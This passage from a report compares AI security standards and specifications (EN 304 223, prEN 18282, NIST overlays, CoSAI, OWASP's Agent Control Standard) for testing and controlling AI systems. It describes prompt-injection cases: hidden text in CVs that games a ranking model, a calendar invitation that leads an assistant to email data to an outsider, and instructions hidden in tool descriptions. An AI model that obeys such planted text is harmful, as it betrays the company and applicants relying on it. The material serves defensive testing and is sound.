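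| What can the company claim? | That it used the guidance | Conformity with the standard | Nothing yet; a presumption of conformity if the Commission cites the final version |

After reading the entry on prompt injection in ISO/IEC 27090, the company could decide to test how its system handles hidden text in CVs, but skipping the test would not breach the standard.

EN 304 223 requires Developers to ensure that every system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment process, and System Operators to test before deployment. Companies also have to re-run evaluations on models that others have released, and can't rely on the original publisher's results alone. The standard only recommends using independent testers and repeating security testing after a major update. The company could run a short garak scan of the chat box, never test how the system handles a CV, and still argue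 that it had met the testing provisions. An assessor would have some basis for objecting, because another part of the standard requires threat analysis.

Under prEN 18282, the company would have to identify the attacks relevant to this system, and hidden text in CVs is an obvious one. It would also have to state what the attacker knows. An applicant probably hasn't seen the ranking instructions but can buy advice from people who have tried many wordings, so testing only one crude sentence would be hard to justify.

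The company would then need a threshold for passing. The draft ties the right level of security to each system's purpose and circumstances, so a single threshold could hardly suit every high-risk system. The company would probably have to choose its own threshold and justify it.

Suppose it decides that fewer than 1% of such attacks may succeed. If each attempt is an independent sample of the attack, and n attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident of meeting the threshold when:

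0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires 299 attempts, or 427 if the evaluator notices only 70% of successful attacks. Since evaluators often disagree, the company should have people check a sample of the verdicts. A presumption of conformity would mean much more if it were based on a test like this than on ten attempts and a loose threshold, even if the paperwork looked the same.

Of the three, the company can therefore conform only to EN 304 223 now, but the draft prEN 18282 is the better plan for the test. The company can use its headings to design a test that also satisfies ETSI's provisions.

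### Whether four years is too slow

The obvious criticism of ISO/IEC 27090 is that four years is a long time to spend developing a standard in this field. Work began in 2022, before ChatGPT and similar chatbots became widespread. The Model Context Protocol and the registries of agent skills came later still. OWASP published three editions of its list for language-model applications during those four years.

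The EU delayed its rules for systems such as recruitment software by 16 months, partly because the standards weren't ready. People who apply for jobs during that time have less legal protection against ranking systems that outsiders can manipulate.

A formal process can be quicker. ETSI turned its technical specification into a European standard in only eight months, but it began with a text that had already been through a British consultation. The speed also made the standard somewhat less precise, for example in its provision about withstanding attacks.

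The case for consensus is strongest where a standard affects legal duties. A presumption of conformity makes it harder for a regulator to challenge a product, so a few vendors writing a standard quickly could set lenient rules for themselves. CEN and CENELEC argue that a slower process lets more people object. Their AI committee includes small firms, academics and non-governmental organisations, and groups representing consumers, workers and the environment can comment on drafts. Contracts and audits also need a stable text. OWASP's code LLM03 has meant something different in each of those three editions, which would be a serious problem in a law.

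The process is less open than that argument suggests. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of harmonised AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Cost is another barrier. DIN sells the draft of EN 18282 from €149.80, whereas EN 304 223 is free to download.

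Consensus seems worth waiting for on questions where interests conflict, such as who has to test, when, and how much evidence is enough. The answers should stay useful for years. Lists of current attacks date quickly, and few people have an interest in disputing them, so standards bodies could leave them to groups like OWASP and MITRE, which can update them every few months.

EN 304 223 cites the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS as references, but a company can conform without consulting either. The method in prEN 18282 should stay current longer. If the provider has to identify the relevant attacks each time it tests, its tests can cover a technique that appears in 2028 without a new edition of the standard.

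## NIST guidance and industry specifications

Until the European standards are ready, companies can use early drafts from NIST and industry groups, which are open to anyone. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. CoSAI has written several papers on agents, and OWASP has taken over a specification for stopping an agent's action before it happens. Most of this work was unfinished in early December 2026.

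### How a control overlay works

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm.

An overlay adapts the controls to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay's writers select controls from the catalogue, reword them, add guidance and fill in values the catalogue leaves blank. NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI in August 2025, after feedback at a workshop, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*.

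In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI. One of its two example systems predicts when machines will need repair. The other scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the initial screening, much like the system the company wants for ranking job applications.

The outline includes 11 worked controls. The entry for RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, shows how an overlay changes a control.

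| Part of the entry | What it contains for RA-05 |
|---|---|
| Moderate baseline | Already includes this control |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation can build on its existing scanning processes and tools |
| Value filled in | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets from its risk assessment |
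| Added discussion | Consider machine-learning libraries, model files and changing computing resources |
| Related attacks | Two codes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks |

The catalogue lets each organisation decide when to scan, and the overlay partly fills this gap. NIST's example CV system learns from the results of interviews and hires, so its owner would have to scan it after any significant update. An assessor could check this by comparing the dates of updates and scans. But the owner would still decide which updates are significant and how often to scan between them.

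RA-05 also sets no pass mark and doesn't specify how to test the model's behaviour. A scan could find an outdated software library but miss that a hidden sentence in a CV moves an applicant to the top. A test for that would fit better under penetration testing, which is among the 48 further controls the outline lists as under consideration.

NIST added discussion to all 11 worked controls but didn't change the wording of any requirement, and it filled in a value for only one, RA-05. Discussion in SP 800-53 explains a control without adding duties, so most of the AI-specific text would be advice. The overlay would still create extra work for a company that meets only the moderate baseline, because six of the 11 controls aren't in that baseline.

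### Five use cases and a late schedule

NIST plans to cover five use cases in four volumes, after an introductory volume on its method (IR 8605).

| Use case | Planned volume | Where it applies in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | Ranking job applications |
| Adapting and using generative AI | IR 8605B | The assistant's language model |
| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | The model's publisher, and perhaps the company's own fine-tuning |
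| Using a single agent | IR 8605D | The assistant's access to email and customer records |
| Using several agents together | IR 8605D | Any later system in which the assistant delegates work |

In its January outline, NIST promised drafts of the introduction and the predictive AI volume by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026. Drafts of the other volumes would follow through 2026 and 2027, and NIST would finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

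NIST appears to have missed the June date. On 20 October, NIST's home page for the project still listed nothing newer than the January outline. The volume on agents, which best fits the company's assistant, comes last in the planned order, so even a draft of it will probably not appear until 2027.

The outline's entry on AC-06, least privilege, is already useful. It applies the control to AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving services and monitoring agents their own identities and restricting service accounts to specific datasets. The company could do the same for its assistant.

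### Why COSAiS became COSIS

The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the White House's 29 September executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official communications. It doesn't require them to change earlier documents, and the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The renaming therefore did not change the January outline, whose title still contains "AI".

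The effect could grow later because the order also starts work on a new federal definition, and Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that US terms may diverge from those in international standards. A more immediate problem is that SP 800-53 already uses "SI" for its System and Information Integrity family of controls. SI-10, for example, concerns checking inputs, not superintelligence. It is worth searching for NIST's guidance under both names.

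### What else NIST has finished

NIST's other work on AI security ranges from a finished publication to a programme with no requirements yet.

| Document or programme | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A, on secure development of generative AI | Final | Nobody, unless a contract or an agency requires it |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Nobody yet |
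| COSIS overlays (IR 8605 series) | Plan, with an outline of one volume | Nobody yet; organisations would apply the controls as needed |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme launched in February 2026 | Nobody |
| Paper on agent identity | Concept paper; comments were due by 2 April 2026 | Nobody |

SP 800-218A adapts NIST's general advice on secure software development to generative AI and to powerful models with both civilian and harmful uses. It identifies the security-critical parts of a model and describes good practices for protecting them. NIST plans to link these practices to SP 800-53 controls in its overlay for developers, so that organisations can use their existing security processes.

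*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It describes what an organisation should achieve and suggests priorities, so it is less specific than an overlay, which lists controls to put in place. According to Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), the profile recommends, for example, that teams understand which business results depend on AI and can respond when an AI system makes a mistake. The company could use the profile to assign responsibility for the assistant, but not to configure its email tool.

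NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that the draft attracted more than 1,400 comments. NIST has been inconsistent about whether the next version will be final. The draft's announcement says it will be, but a NIST news release promised another public draft in 2026, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) also includes one. The project's current page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

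NIST is not a regulator, and Goodwin Procter describes the profile as voluntary for most organisations. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and people suing a company might still use it to judge whether the company took reasonable care. That is plausible for a finished profile, but a preliminary draft is a weak standard because NIST may change the recommendation that a company failed to follow.

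According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST's initiative aims to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST argues that without reliable agents and shared protocols, companies may face a fragmented market and be slow to adopt the technology.

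Identity matters because many agents act for somebody else. When an assistant requests a customer's file from a database, the request needs to identify the agent, the employee it is working for, and what that employee has permitted. If the assistant uses the employee's login, the database can't distinguish its requests from the employee's. NIST requested comments on agent identity by 2 April and, separately, on securing agents by 9 March (Pillsbury, 2026), but neither request sets a requirement.

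MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their intended task during training or testing. NIST may revise its advice on logs too, so that investigators can reconstruct what a model or agent did.

### Guidance from Singapore and China

Some Asian governments have already published final guidance. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its voluntary *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide to practical measures. The guidelines cover a system's life cycle from planning to disposal, much as EN 304 223 does. In October 2025, the agency began consulting on an addendum about AI agents.

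China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The "GB/T" prefix means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. It covers training data and models, but much of it concerns illegal or harmful content, so it would help the company less with malicious emails than a reader might expect from its title.

### CoSAI's members and papers

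The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) started in 2024 and operates under OASIS Open, an open standards consortium. Its premier sponsors are EY, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, and Anthropic is also a sponsor. OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance have joined its technical steering committee, which should help these groups avoid duplicating guidance.

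The coalition has four workstreams. They cover the AI supply chain, preparing defenders, risk governance, and secure designs for agents. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) lists six main publications between September 2025 and May 2026:

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *Signing ML Artifacts* | Signed records for models |
| October 2025 | *AI Incident Response Framework* | Handling attacks and failures |
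| January 2026 | *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* | Threats to agents that use outside tools |
| March 2026 | *The Future of Agentic Security* | Groups of agents working inside companies |
| April 2026 | *Agentic Identity and Access Management* | Agents' identities and permissions |
| May 2026 | *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* | Who is responsible for which safeguards |

CoSAI published a paper on agent identity in the same month that NIST closed its comments on the subject. The two documents have different purposes, since NIST was asking what its project should cover, but a company that needs advice now will find more from CoSAI.

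The Coalition for Secure AI's paper on Model Context Protocol (MCP) security describes nearly forty threats in twelve categories and suggests ways to reduce them. The categories include access control, input checking, supply-chain integrity and visibility into what a system is doing, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026).

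The paper also separates familiar security problems that AI makes worse from attacks that exist only because a language model uses tools. The company's expenses server could suffer from both kinds:

- Someone steals the password that the assistant uses to log in to the server. This is a familiar problem, but an agent may make it worse by having access to several systems at once.
- Someone hides an instruction in a tool's description, and the model follows it. Ordinary software wouldn't obey a sentence in a description, so this attack depends on the model.

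This separation helps a company assign the work. Its existing security team can handle the stolen password with ordinary methods, while the hidden instruction requires checking how the model chooses and uses tools.

CoSAI's paper lists fewer attacks on MCP systems than Rostamzadeh and colleagues do, but it isn't necessarily less complete, because one broad threat can be split into several narrow ones. It also groups threats by security problem rather than by where a defence belongs.

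The mitigations in CoSAI's MCP paper are recommendations, not test results. CoSAI is preparing a second version, so a contract that refers to the paper should name the version. CoSAI is also preparing guidance on zero trust (checking every request instead of trusting anything inside the network) and a maturity model for the integrity of models and related files.

OWASP also publishes *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* for people who write MCP servers. This guide would be more useful to the company than CoSAI's paper if its engineers build a server, but less useful if the company only connects to servers.

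### What the Agent Control Standard specifies

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) describes a shared way for security software to stop or change an agent's actions. Its developers released version 0.1.0 under the MIT licence on 27 May 2026 and later donated it to OWASP, which announced the donation on 2 September. Both of the project's coordinators at launch work for Zenity, a company that sells security for agents.

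ACS relies on hooks, which are points where an agent's platform pauses and asks another program for a decision. Suppose the assistant has read the malicious calendar invitation and is about to email the price list to an outsider. ACS would work like this:

1. The assistant requests the email tool.
2. Before the tool runs, the platform sends details of the request to a "Guardian Agent", a separate program that applies the company's rules.
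3. The Guardian Agent replies with a verdict of allow, deny or modify.
4. The platform carries out the verdict and records the event.

The Guardian Agent checks the action itself, as do execution rails and the action gate for agent skills. ACS adds a shared format, so a company could use one Guardian Agent with assistants from several suppliers.

The *Agent Observability Standard*, an unfinished specification hosted by OWASP, has a similar design and includes a good example of a "modify" verdict. An agent requests every detail of every customer from a database, and the Guardian Agent changes the request so that it returns only the names and identification numbers of up to 100 customers. The agent can continue its task with much less data at risk.

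That specification also has a limitation that matters for email. A Guardian Agent can block a document that the agent retrieves from a knowledge base but can't edit it. If an otherwise useful document contains a malicious instruction, the company must either lose the document or let the model read the instruction.

ACS has three parts, as the Agent Control Standard project's launch announcement explains:

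- "Instrument" defines the hooks and verdicts. Hooks apply when an agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent, among other events.
- "Trace" defines how to record these events in OpenTelemetry and OCSF, two existing formats for monitoring software and reporting security events.
- "Inspect" defines a list of the agent's models, tools and other components that updates as they change. It extends existing formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX.

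A platform can support ACS without all of this. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes a small required core and optional layers for monitoring, component lists, tracking data and signatures. That makes adoption easier, but two products that both claim to support ACS could support very different parts of it. Fogel also lists two further verdicts, asking about an action and deferring it, which the launch announcement doesn't mention.

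### What ACS leaves for later

Version 0.1 of the Agent Control Standard is a public preview. A copy of its repository contains a plan, though the developers may have since changed the original.

| Version | Planned contents |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Documentation, definitions, and requirements for records and component lists |
| 1 | Working hooks, a sample Guardian Agent, and support in client software for MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents |
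| 2 | Requirements and converters for the component-list formats |
| 3 | "Deny" and "modify" in MCP and A2A themselves, and a working agent that supports both |

The most useful security function therefore comes last. Version 0.1 defines a "deny" verdict, but the plan doesn't include a working agent that obeys it until version 3. Other developers can build one sooner because the text is public. Until they do, it's hard to know whether the definitions are complete, because gaps often appear only when two teams try to connect their software.

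Work has also started on agents' identities and short-lived credentials, and on agents that write software. The identity work overlaps with NIST's concept paper and CoSAI's April publication.

### When a specification becomes a standard in practice

ACS is a specification rather than a formal standard because no recognised standards body has voted to adopt it. OWASP can still call it a standard because anyone may use the word, and software developers often use it for any shared interface they hope others will follow.

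If most products use the same interface, a company has to support it whether or not a committee ever voted on it. Several groups hope their specifications will become that widely used, but they may not. Gen, a consumer security company, has issued its own AI Agent Runtime Safety Standard. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* and a different OWASP document are both called ACS, so a supplier that advertises "ACS support" should say which one it means.

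A document can carry a standards body's name and still have no formal standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a common record of agents' conversations, but it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. CoSAI is a project of the standards body OASIS Open, but its MCP paper is a white paper, not a standard.

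The best evidence of adoption of OWASP's ACS would be a major agent platform that includes its hooks by default, and a Guardian Agent from one company that works with another company's agent without special code. Contracts that require a particular version would be further evidence, as would a public test suite that products can fail. Sponsors and endorsements are much weaker evidence, because they require little commitment and don't show that anyone runs the software.

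By this measure, there is little evidence of adoption. Fogel says that Pillar Security is adopting ACS across its products, but Pillar helped found the project and sells runtime protection. Support from security vendors also isn't enough to make the system work, because a Guardian Agent can't block an email unless the platform pauses before sending it.

Gen reports that its developers could block an action on one platform but couldn't see the same action on another, because the second platform never reported it. This is a good argument for a common interface, but progress is likely to be slow because there are more than a dozen such platforms and each one's developers have to make the change.

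### How the documents compare on agent security

Agents are hard to write guidance for because the technology changes quickly and a mistake can cause immediate harm. The next table compares three of the documents with EN 304 223, the formal standard that a company can already follow.

| | NIST's overlays | CoSAI's MCP paper | OWASP's ACS | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No agent draft listed by October 2026 | Published January 2026 | Preview in May 2026 | Adopted December 2025 |
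| Openness | Anyone may comment | Anyone may contribute; sponsors support the work | Anyone may contribute or copy it; a vendor's staff coordinated the launch | National bodies vote |
| Authority | Builds on controls that federal agencies have to use | None of its own | None of its own | Supports a formal claim of conformity |
| Testability | Assessors can check controls, but the outline says little about model behaviour | Has threats and mitigations to check against | Testers can see whether the platform obeys a verdict | Some provisions are precise, others vague |

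Industry groups are addressing agents in detail faster than NIST, with CoSAI publishing six papers in nine months. This is partly because they produce different kinds of documents. A NIST overlay has to fit a catalogue that federal agencies already use, and a careless control could create years of unnecessary paperwork, whereas CoSAI can replace an unhelpful recommendation in the next version.

All of these processes let outsiders contribute, but the people with time to contribute often have products to sell. Zenity and Pillar would both benefit if companies came to see runtime control as essential. That doesn't make the ACS design bad, and the MIT licence lets competitors use it for free, but someone without a product to sell should test whether ACS works. NIST has no product to sell, which is a good reason for it to stay involved even if it can't keep up with the industry's pace.

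ACS should eventually be the easiest of the four to test, because an action either happens or doesn't. But even if the hook works in testing, the company's rules might permit the wrong recipient, the assistant might leak data through a route that has no hook, or a falsified summary could pass.

In the trade publication Forkast, Hayes argues that OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation are converging on a shared set of rules for agents without formal coordination. The designs have a lot in common, and the OWASP and Microsoft specifications both include checking an action before it runs. But developers can agree on an idea and still build products that don't work together. Some competing documents also use the same abbreviation, which suggests poor coordination.

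The documents complement each other. EN 304 223 limits a system's access to what its function requires, but it doesn't prescribe a way to block a particular email. ACS describes a way to block it but leaves the company to decide what to block. CoSAI's paper can help the company think of attacks its rules should cover.

For now, the company should ask a supplier for more than "ACS compliance". It could describe the behaviour it wants and ask for a demonstration. The supplier would plant the malicious invitation, show that the platform stops the email before the tool runs, and produce a record of the refusal. It should then disconnect the program that makes the decisions and repeat the attack. Microsoft's specification requires a platform to block an action that needs approval if no approval service is available, and the company should insist on the same behaviour when the decision program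 is disconnected.
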